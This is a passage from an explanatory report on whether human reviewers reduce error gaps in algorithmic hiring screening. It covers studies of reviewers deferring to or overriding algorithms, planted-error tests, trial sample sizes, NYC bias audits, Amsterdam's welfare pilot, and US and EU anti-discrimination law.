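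What the advice contains also matters. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, model a person who starts with exaggerated beliefs about the difference between two groups and then sees a prediction. Suppose a reviewer expects group A to average 60 and group B to average 40, when the true averages are 52 and 48. A prediction of 50 based on both groups together agrees with what the reviewer already expected overall, so the reviewer goes on believing in a 20-point difference. Separate predictions of 52 and 48 challenge that belief. If the reviewer gives the data 90% of the weight, the estimates become

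group A: 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 52 = 52.8

group B: 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 48 = 47.2

The difference falls to 5.6 points. An automated rule would reverse the ranking, because the combined prediction treats everyone alike and the separate predictions leave a difference of 4 points. A company that hides group membership from its screener may therefore equalise the scores without correcting its reviewers' mistaken beliefs.

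In a preliminary test of the idea, 1,241 online participants made 14,248 guesses about other people's scores on a maths test. They saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, plus an average score for similar people. When that average combined men and women, participants guessed that women had scored lower overall, although women had scored higher. When they saw separate averages for men and women, the difference between their guesses for the two groups was indistinguishable from zero.

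The result depends on whether the men and women compared have the same age and education. When they did, participants who saw combined averages rated them about equally, and separate averages led participants to rate the women higher. Participants misjudged how education and age related to maths scores for each gender, rather than marking down women with the same profile as men. Gillis and colleagues measured average guesses, so the test shows that advice can correct a belief about a group. It does not show that advice helps reviewers tell good applicants from bad ones within that group.

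### Overrides that make decisions worse

Besides copying the screener, reviewers may overrule it when it is right. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test gave managers a recommendation on each applicant, which they were free to ignore. Testing increased new recruits' average time in the job by about 15%. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who more often hired against the recommendations ended up with worse recruits.

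A manager who knew something useful that the test had missed should have hired better recruits by making exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. However, time in the job is measured only for people who were hired, so it can't be used to count the good applicants a manager turned away. A few managers could also have made sound exceptions even though the average result was worse.

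*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares bail judges' overrides of a risk score with what the score alone would have achieved, judging both by misconduct before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it didn't have. An average over all reviewers can therefore hide the few who are worth keeping on the task.

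Reviewers can also override recommendations more often for one group. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) studies Kentucky after a law made release without a cash payment the default recommendation for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges overrode the recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Because the outcome studied is the bail decision, the difference in overrides does not by itself show which overrides were wrong.

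Uneven overrides can widen the company's error gap even if reviewers believe they are only being careful. Suppose reviewers check everyone the screener accepted and reject 5% of group A and 10% of group B, unable to distinguish qualified people from unqualified ones. Group A loses 8 of its 160 qualified recruits and group B loses 12 of its 120. The false negative rates rise to 24% and 46%, and the gap grows from 20 to 22 percentage points.

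If discretion is this unreliable, a more uniform rule might be the better choice. *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2008) examines whether such a rule shuts out minority applicants who score lower on tests, as many people expect. It studies a national retailer whose 1,363 stores switched from informal screening to a standard job test within about a year. Minority applicants scored lower on the test, but the switch had no measurable effect on the share of minority workers hired. It also raised the average time that recruits stayed by 10% or more, with similar gains for minority and other recruits.

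Their explanation is that informal screening had already picked up the same average differences, though less precisely, so the test added information about individuals without adding negative information about the group. This study measured hiring shares and job tenure, so it can't show how many qualified applicants the stores missed in each group. Still, it gives reason not to assume that human decisions are better for the disadvantaged group than a test, and a company has to compare the test with the reviewers it actually has.

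### Child protection workers

The best-known evidence in favour of reviewers comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, scores reports of possible child neglect. Workers see the score and decide whether to "screen in" the child, which means sending someone to investigate. A 2022 paper by Cheng, Stapleton and others found that workers reduced the racial gap that the tool alone would have produced. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the calculations for 35,697 children in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

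| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened in before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screened in by workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Screened in if the tool alone had decided | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The gap in the workers' decisions was less than half of what the tool alone would have produced, but almost the same as before the county had a tool. We can't tell from the totals whether workers spotted the cases where the score was misleading or went on deciding much as they always had.

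Stapleton and colleagues also compared accuracy, judged by whether a child later went into foster care. Accuracy for Black and white children differed by 13.6 points for the tool alone and 5.8 points for workers with the tool. Overall accuracy was 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. In the first paper, the tool was more accurate, at 51.0% compared with 46.5% for the workers. A change in the data reversed that order, and Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate.

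Foster care placement is a doubtful standard for judging the workers' decisions. An investigation can lead to a placement, and workers who screen in a child may want to find out whether the family needs help; they aren't predicting a placement. The narrower gap in screening is therefore firmer evidence than the accuracy figures, but it is evidence about which children are investigated.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool, covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five workers discussed each report. For a random half of families, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. Grimon and Mills linked the children to hospital records to measure harm without relying on the agency's own decisions.

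Children whose teams had the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A broader index of harm, which combined six kinds of hospital visit, fell by a statistically significant 0.05 standard deviations. The total number of investigations didn't change. Teams chose better among the reports rather than simply investigating more of the high-scoring children, and the gains were largest in complicated cases.

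Among children with below-median risk scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. Teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the size of that change is very uncertain. Differences in harm between disadvantaged and other children also shrank by half or more, but these reductions were not statistically significant.

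The trial is the strongest of these studies, but it tested adding a score to human judgement, and the company is considering the reverse. For legal and practical reasons, Grimon and Mills couldn't let the algorithm decide alone for some families, so they estimated what would have happened if it had. In those estimates, workers with the tool did better than the algorithm on both harm and equity.

### What helps reviewers find mistakes

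The Colorado workers had a large advantage over the algorithm because they heard what the caller had just reported, which the algorithm didn't use. Its score summarised the family's past contact with the agency and other services. A child with no history could therefore have a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the law required the agency to investigate, and a high score could come from a long history even when the new report did not describe abuse or neglect. Notes from team discussions suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together the family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed.

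Most participants in the laboratory experiments had no information that the AI lacked. In the Joint Research Centre's study, they saw the same facts as the AI, so their overrides could only reflect a different view of those facts. The professionals believed they could judge "soft" qualities better than a machine, but they couldn't watch an interview or call anyone during the task. This gives the company a reason to provide reviewers of group B with a work sample or a guide to foreign grades before asking them to disagree with the screener.

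The order in which reviewers see information may matter too. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, over 27 months. For each vacancy, recruiters saw an AI-generated list of 100 candidates. They could use the list and then search the database themselves, or skip the list and only search. The portal hid candidates' names, photographs and gender.

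Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates. Contacting the top candidates on the AI list without review would have given a ratio of 0.70. Recruiters who ignored the list reached 0.81, and those who used it reached 0.85. For recruiters who used the list, the ratio was 0.79 among candidates they took from it and 0.88 among those they found afterwards in their own searches. Recruiters who looked at the list first still searched more widely, and the list may even have prompted them to do so.

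Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on how hard the vacancy looked and its industry. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 could therefore come from differences between the vacancies. The ratios also compare the people selected with everyone in the database, whether or not they could do the job, so a ratio below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that someone made a mistake. Jobindex did not know who was eventually hired, so it could not count the qualified candidates recruiters missed.

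When recruiters in the Danish data used the list, the ratio rose from 0.73 for candidates whose summary they saw to 0.78 for those whose CV they opened and 0.85 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer scrutiny made the selection fairer. They also suggest that some of the month-to-month variation came from busy periods, when the company told recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy, though they didn't test this directly.

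A time limit that looks neutral can hurt the group whose files take longer to check. Suppose a local transcript (group A) takes 10 minutes to check and a foreign one (group B) takes 30. With a target of 20 minutes per file, reviewers won't have enough time for group B's files, so they will probably fall back on the screener's decisions for those files, where the screener is least accurate. The company should set a separate target for each group, or count hours spent on review instead of files completed.

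A good screener can also make reviewers careless. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a better AI. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". Reviewers who learn to trust the company's screener on group A's files may also trust it on group B's, where it is wrong more often.

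Feedback might prevent this, but reviewers rarely get any. In follow-up interviews, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said they couldn't judge their own decisions or the AI's because nobody told them the results. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both, along with regular monitoring and data for decision-makers on their own performance and possible biases. These proposals are sensible, but the experiment didn't test them.

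Ordinary feedback would also be lopsided, because the company sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. Reviewers who learn only from bad hires will become stricter and produce more false negatives. They also need examples of wrongly rejected people.

The evidence on training is thinner. Wilson and colleagues asked some participants to take an implicit association test before they screened résumés. The test, which some employers use in bias training, uses reaction times to measure how strongly people link, for example, race and social status. Taking it first seemed to shift choices by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Before their trial, the Colorado workers went through examples of cases where following the score would be wrong. This more concrete training seems the better model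 for the company, whose reviewers need to learn how a foreign transcript can mislead the screener more than they need a general warning about bias.

### Planting errors before launch

The company can't learn from these studies how its own reviewers will perform, but it can find out with a planted-error test. In this test, the company gives reviewers files whose correct answers it already knows, along with screener decisions, some of which are deliberately wrong.

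The company first needs qualified and unqualified people from each group. Past recruits with work-test results are the easiest to find, but the screener accepted all of them, so their files may be clearer than those of the people it wrongly rejects. The company should add rejected applicants who later took a work sample or were given a place at random. It can also alter some files, for example by removing a required qualification. Altered files test whether reviewers notice a particular fact, but not whether they can judge ability that the file doesn't show.

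Different reviewers then see the same file with the right decision, the wrong decision or no decision, assigned at random. Because the applicant is the same in all three versions, differences in reviewers' judgments between versions come from what they saw and not from the applicant. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which files are tests. They should have the same evidence and time limits as they will after launch.

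Suppose the results for qualified applicants are as follows.

| What reviewers see | Qualified people accepted: A | Qualified people accepted: B |
|---|---|---|
| No screener decision | 80% | 50% |
| A wrong decision to reject | 60% | 20% |
| A right decision to accept | 90% | 85% |

The row without a screener decision shows that reviewers on their own are 30 points worse at recognising qualified people in group B than in group A, so they lack evidence or the skill to use it. The row below shows that a wrong decision lowers the acceptance rate for qualified people by 20 points in group A and 30 in group B. A test that showed reviewers only correct decisions would have missed most of this, because acceptance rates are then almost equal, at 90% and 85%.

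The company can use these figures to compare remedies. Among the 200 highest-scoring rejects in group B, 40 are qualified. If reviewers see the screener's decision, they accept 8 of the 40, leaving a gap of 16 points. If the company hides the decision, they accept 20 and the gap is 10 points. If it also trains them to recognise qualified people in group B as well as they do in group A, they accept 32 and the gap is 4 points. Hiding the decision and training the reviewers each narrow the gap by 6 points here, but with other results, one of them might not narrow it at all.

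The same test needs to include unqualified people, some of them shown to reviewers with a wrong decision to accept. Otherwise reviewers could score perfectly by accepting everyone. For each group, the company should record how often reviewers correct wrong decisions and how often they overturn correct ones.

The planted mistakes should resemble the screener's real ones. Wilson told the University of Washington that people accepted the AI's biases unless these were obvious, so a test full of absurd decisions would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. For group B, a better test case is an applicant with an excellent degree whose foreign grading scale makes the marks look mediocre.

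The share of planted mistakes also affects how well reviewers do. About one in ten of the screener's rejections in group B is wrong. If half the decisions in the test are wrong, reviewers will soon become suspicious and do better than they would at work. At the realistic rate, a test needs about 1,000 rejected files to include 100 wrong rejections. A company that cannot test that many could use a higher share of mistakes before launch to compare ways of reviewing, then treat the results as optimistic until it has data from ordinary queues.

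If reviewers corrected 60% of the wrong rejections in one group and 20% in the other, the company could estimate the difference to within about 12 points using 100 wrong rejections from each group. With 25 from each, the margin would be about 25 points. These margins assume that the judgements are independent. If two reviewers make all the judgements, the results mostly describe those two people, so the company should spread the files over as many reviewers as it can. It should also look at each reviewer's results separately, since the bail study suggests that a minority may be much better than the rest.

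The company should set its pass mark before it sees the results. If it wants reviews of group B's top 200 rejects to cut the gap to 10 points, reviewers must accept at least 20 of the 40 qualified people, or 50%. In a sample of 100 planted rejections, they would need to correct about 60 for the company to be reasonably sure that their true rate is above 50%. The company also needs a limit on new false positives. If reviewers fail, it can change the evidence, training or screen they use and test them again with new files.

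A few planted files each month after launch would show whether reviewers are starting to copy the screener. The files should belong to past or invented applicants, so that no one loses a job because of a test. Reviewers should learn the right answers soon afterwards, including which good applicants they turned away, since they will almost never find that out in their everyday work.

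## Auditing the whole process and meeting legal limits

To find out how many qualified people from group B still miss out once review is running, the company has to audit the final decisions, which reflect the combined effects of the screener, the reviewers and any delay. A planted-error test can't measure this.

An audit of the screener alone would show a 20-point gap in false negatives whatever the reviewers did. In the earlier calculations, the same screener followed by 200 reviews produced final gaps of 4 to 32 points, depending on which files the reviewers opened. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people, and that researchers should study the whole organisation that uses it.

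Narayanan also complains that vendors of hiring tools advertise bias audits without allowing independent tests of whether the tools predict job performance. A screener that accepted 20% of each group at random would have no error gap, but it would reject 80% of the qualified people in both groups. The audit should therefore report each group's error rates as well as the gap. It should also keep the screener's original decision on every file, so the company can tell whether a mistake came from the screener or the reviewer.

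### Switching review on and off at random

A randomised trial would let the company compare screening with and without review over the same period. If it instead measured the gap this year, introduced review and measured it again next year, changes in the applicants, the vacancies or the screener could also affect the result.

Suppose the company plans to review a random quarter of the group B applicants its screener rejects. It randomly assigns each group B applicant to one of two arms. It carries out the reviews only in the first arm and lets the screener's decisions stand in the second. The screener and its pass mark stay the same throughout.

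The company also needs outcomes for the people it rejects, because it otherwise sees only how the people it hires perform (the selective labels problem). It can offer a paid work-sample test to a random selection of rejected applicants from both arms and give recruits the same test. The markers shouldn't know an applicant's name, arm or earlier result. The company shouldn't rely on supervisors' ratings instead, because those may be biased. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) warn in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that error rates are a poor measure when the recorded outcome is itself biased.

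The company then compares false negative and false positive rates between the arms. It should count people in the arm they were assigned to, even if a reviewer never reached their file. Anyone still waiting at the deadline counts as rejected.

The number of qualified applicants needed in each arm is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the false negative rates without and with review. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a fall from 40% to 32%, the formula gives about 560 qualified people. If 20% of applicants are qualified, that means 2,800 applicants per arm. These figures are calculations for the example and don't come from a published trial.

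| Fall in group B's false negative rate | Qualified B applicants per arm | All B applicants per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 24% (reviewers check the highest-scoring rejects) | 130 | 650 |
| 40% to 32% (reviewers check random rejects) | 560 | 2,800 |
| 40% to 38% (reviewers mostly copy the screener) | 9,300 | 47,000 |

With 1,000 group B applicants in each hiring round, reaching the sample size in the middle row would take nearly six rounds. That figure also assumes that every rejected applicant takes the work sample. If only one in four did, the company would need about 7,700 applicants per arm, because it would have to estimate the number of missed people from a smaller sample.

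Reviewing group A as well requires a larger trial because the company must then measure a change in both groups. It would need about 19,000 applicants in total to detect an eight-point fall in the gap while group A's rate stays at 20%.

When the number of places is fixed, someone whom reviewers rescue in one arm of the trial may take a job from someone in the other. The company can avoid this by assigning all applicants for a vacancy to the same arm, but their results tend to be similar, so each applicant adds less information. With 20 qualified group B applicants per vacancy and a correlation of 0.05 between their results, the trial would have to be almost twice as large.

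A smaller employer could compare each final decision with the screener's stored decision on the same file. This takes far fewer applicants because each file serves as its own control, but it wouldn't show whether review made people drop out or took places from others.

A lottery is a reasonable way to share out scarce reviews, though withholding review from half of the applicants may seem unfair. Even without the trial, staff could review only a quarter of the rejected applicants. Everyone in the trial should still be able to ask for a human to look at their case, and European law may require this.

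### What to watch between trials

A trial can take years, so the company also needs measures it can check every month. The simplest is the number of reviews in each group. Suppose the rule assigns 200 reviews to random rejects from group B, but reviewers put off the foreign transcripts and spend 120 of those reviews on random rejects from group A. The monthly total is still 200, but the false negative rates are 17.6% in group A and 36.8% in group B, a gap of 19.2 points instead of 12.

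The company can also check the override rate each month. At the accuracy assumed earlier, careful reviewers would overturn about 17 of 100 randomly chosen group B rejections. If they overturned fewer than five, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the company should check the reviewers' answers on planted files.

Narrowing the gap in one type of error can also widen the gap in the other, as happened when reviewers checked everyone the screener had accepted from group B. A manager who saw only the false positive figures would have thought that programme a success, even though it raised false negatives. Both error rates should appear on the same page, along with waiting times and the number of people who withdrew.

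### Audits that count selection rates

The audits that New York City requires would miss the company's problem because they compare applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, not by country of training. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool has to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group to give an impact ratio.

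If it did, the company's screener would have a perfect impact ratio of 1, because it accepts 20% of both groups. But if the audit covered decisions after review, the ratio would get worse as the error gap narrowed.

| | Selection rate: A | Selection rate: B | Impact ratio | Gap in false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | 20 points |
| Review 200 random rejects from B | 20% | 23.4% | 0.85 | 12 points |
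| Review B's 200 highest-scoring rejects | 20% | 24.8% | 0.81 | 4 points |

The most effective review leaves the company's impact ratio just above the four-fifths guideline of 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but an employer trying to keep its ratio above 0.8 would have a reason to stop reviewing.

For tools that produce scores, the law requires comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. If two groups differ only in noise, half of each scores above the median, so the ratio of the shares is 1 no matter how badly the tool measures one group. But the employer's actual pass mark may be much higher, and at that level noise does affect who passes.

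Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 116 of these audits. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, and 83% lacked demographic data for some applicants. If all the applicants with missing data had belonged to whichever group was under examination, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, and the figure fell to 28% when those applicants were assumed to have the same mix of groups as everyone else.

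Employers can also rely on data pooled from other employers, or on test data if they have too little of their own. One auditor generated scores with a random-number function. Gerchick and colleagues point out that such results may be unrelated to how the tool treats real applicants.

*Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers in the law's first months and found that 18 had published audit reports and 13 had published notices. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. Adding human review could take a tool outside the law if the tool's output no longer counts for more than any other criterion.

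Official checks were weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller. The city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

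### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam went further than New York requires by measuring errors before and after launch. Its Smart Check algorithm was meant to take over from caseworkers in deciding which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, so the review itself is the burden here.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out gender and nationality. It measured fairness by the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, designed further tests, which the city ran on its own records. The original model produced these results.

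| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but a flag was more likely to be wrong for a Dutch applicant. The city then reweighted the training data to reduce the bias against people with non-Western nationality, and the gap on its chosen measure nearly disappeared. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not been checking it.

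Amsterdam also measured its caseworkers' errors by group. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), they had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Organisations seldom collect this data before launching a model, and without it the city couldn't have compared the model's errors with those of the process it was replacing.

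In 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. According to Lighthouse's analysis, the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports instead that the model seemed to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Both agree that the alderman responsible stopped the project in November 2023 because the city couldn't rule out discrimination.

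The pilot may have been too small to settle the matter. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher among women would be 12.2%. The 2.2-point difference would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

The pilot also lacked a randomised comparison. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first check, although the Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications. Randomly assigning applications to the model or to caseworkers would have shown whether the model or a change in the applicants caused the reversal.

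The published bias figures also cover only the model's flags. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check, describes three further steps in which different employees confirmed the flag, investigated and made the final decision. The figures don't show whether those employees corrected the model's mistakes equally well for each group.

### Choosing files by group under American law

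The company got its best results by sending reviewers to group B, but this may be unlawful if the company defines the group by a protected characteristic. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to treat applicants differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, a practice called disparate treatment. Country of training isn't on the list, but it often correlates with national origin.

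If the company chose which files to review by national origin, a qualified applicant from group A who was rejected could object that only group B's rejected applicants got a second chance. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an employer can't take race-conscious action to avoid a disparate-impact claim unless it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable. The company would find that hard to show if it selected both groups at equal rates, as in the running example. In 2025, the Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that majority-group plaintiffs don't face a higher burden of proof.

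The company could answer that a review only gathers evidence, that everyone still has to meet the same standard, and that group A's files have already had an accurate reading. If places aren't limited, a second look at one file takes nothing from anyone else. This defence is weaker when places are scarce, because each person from group B whom reviewers accept after a second look displaces someone else.

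The law is clearer about lowering group B's pass mark. Since 1991, Title VII has banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Review doesn't change the scores or the cut-off, but a challenger might still argue that letting staff overturn results for only one group amounts to altering them. The courts haven't settled this.

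The company could instead base eligibility for review on the applicant's file, for example by reviewing every transcript from a college that appears fewer than 50 times in the training data. This rule would include an American who graduated from an obscure foreign college and exclude an immigrant who studied locally, so it follows the cause of the noise more closely than nationality does. It is also easier to defend legally, unless a court concludes that the company chose it to favour one national-origin group.

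### Disparate impact and the Workday case

A rule that treats everyone the same can also be unlawful under the theory of disparate impact if it excludes one group disproportionately and the employer can't justify it as necessary for the job. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump signed an order on April 23, 2025 directing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using this theory in civil rights enforcement. The order doesn't repeal Title VII, which has contained an explicit disparate-impact provision since 1991. Workers can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws.

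In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a fair overall outcome doesn't excuse a test that disproportionately excludes one group along the way. An employer therefore needs selection rates for the screener as well as for the whole process.

*Mobley v. Workday* tests how the theory applies to AI screening. Job applicants are suing Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) let an age-discrimination claim proceed provisionally as a nationwide collective action. The judge reasoned that applicants could challenge Workday's recommendation system together, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight.

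Workday argues that older applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Two federal appeals courts have agreed, according to HR Dive. Judge Rita Lin did not, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June she had also allowed claims under California employment law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California.

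Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject proposed classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. The hearing is due on March 9, 2027. The court has not found that the software discriminated.

Much of the dispute is about the whole hiring process. Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine the decisions job by job. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections and lack of response from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison resembles a trial with the screener on and off, but the employers chose whether to turn on the feature, and the reports come from people who are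 suing. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data contain no ages. A company that never records group membership may find it equally hard to show that its process is fair.

### California and Colorado

California regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems and make an employer's anti-bias testing relevant to a claim. Separate state privacy rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, including hiring and lending. Businesses already using such technology must comply by January 1, 2027. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision, so reviewers who copy the screener wouldn't qualify.

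Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. As passed, it required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also gave people a right to appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature later postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. Employers should check for further amendments before designing their review around the original text.

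### Human review in European law

The European Union's AI Act treats hiring and credit scoring as high-risk uses. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. It also lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, when they can't detect or correct bias in another way. The company wouldn't need this exception to compare applicants by country of training, which isn't one of the sensitive categories.

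Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to over-reliance on its output and overriding it. The planted-error test is one way to find out whether people do this in practice. The Act originally applied these duties to hiring and credit from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest, so employers need to confirm the date in the amended law.

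The General Data Protection Regulation already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

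Reviewing 200 files doesn't solve this problem for the company's other 1,800 applicants, because the decisions about them are still fully automated. A signature from someone who never looks at the file doesn't solve it either. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

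### Uncertainty as a neutral trigger

A company can select cases for review by how uncertain the screener's predictions are, without using group membership. In the example with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, reviewing every reject with at least a 20% chance of being qualified would cover about 11% of group A and 20% of group B. A pooled model that didn't account for which scores were noisier would miss much of this difference.

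Sargeant and colleagues analyse such rules under British law, which separates direct from indirect discrimination much as EU law does. Choosing files by a protected characteristic risks direct discrimination, and good intentions are no defence. British law does allow proportionate "positive action" to help a disadvantaged group, so an employer could argue that its rule qualifies. Sargeant and colleagues think an uncertainty threshold is unlikely to be direct discrimination, because uncertainty depends on data quality and model fit as well as on who the applicant is.

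The threshold could still discriminate indirectly. If it sends one group into a slower and less consistent process more often than others, the organisation has to show that this is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim, such as preventing wrongful rejections. A court would ask whether review reduces errors, and whether recalibrating the model or using a less burdensome form of review would work as well. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that existing evidence on human overrides is strong enough to support a general claim. The company's own trial could supply better evidence if it measured waiting times as well as errors.
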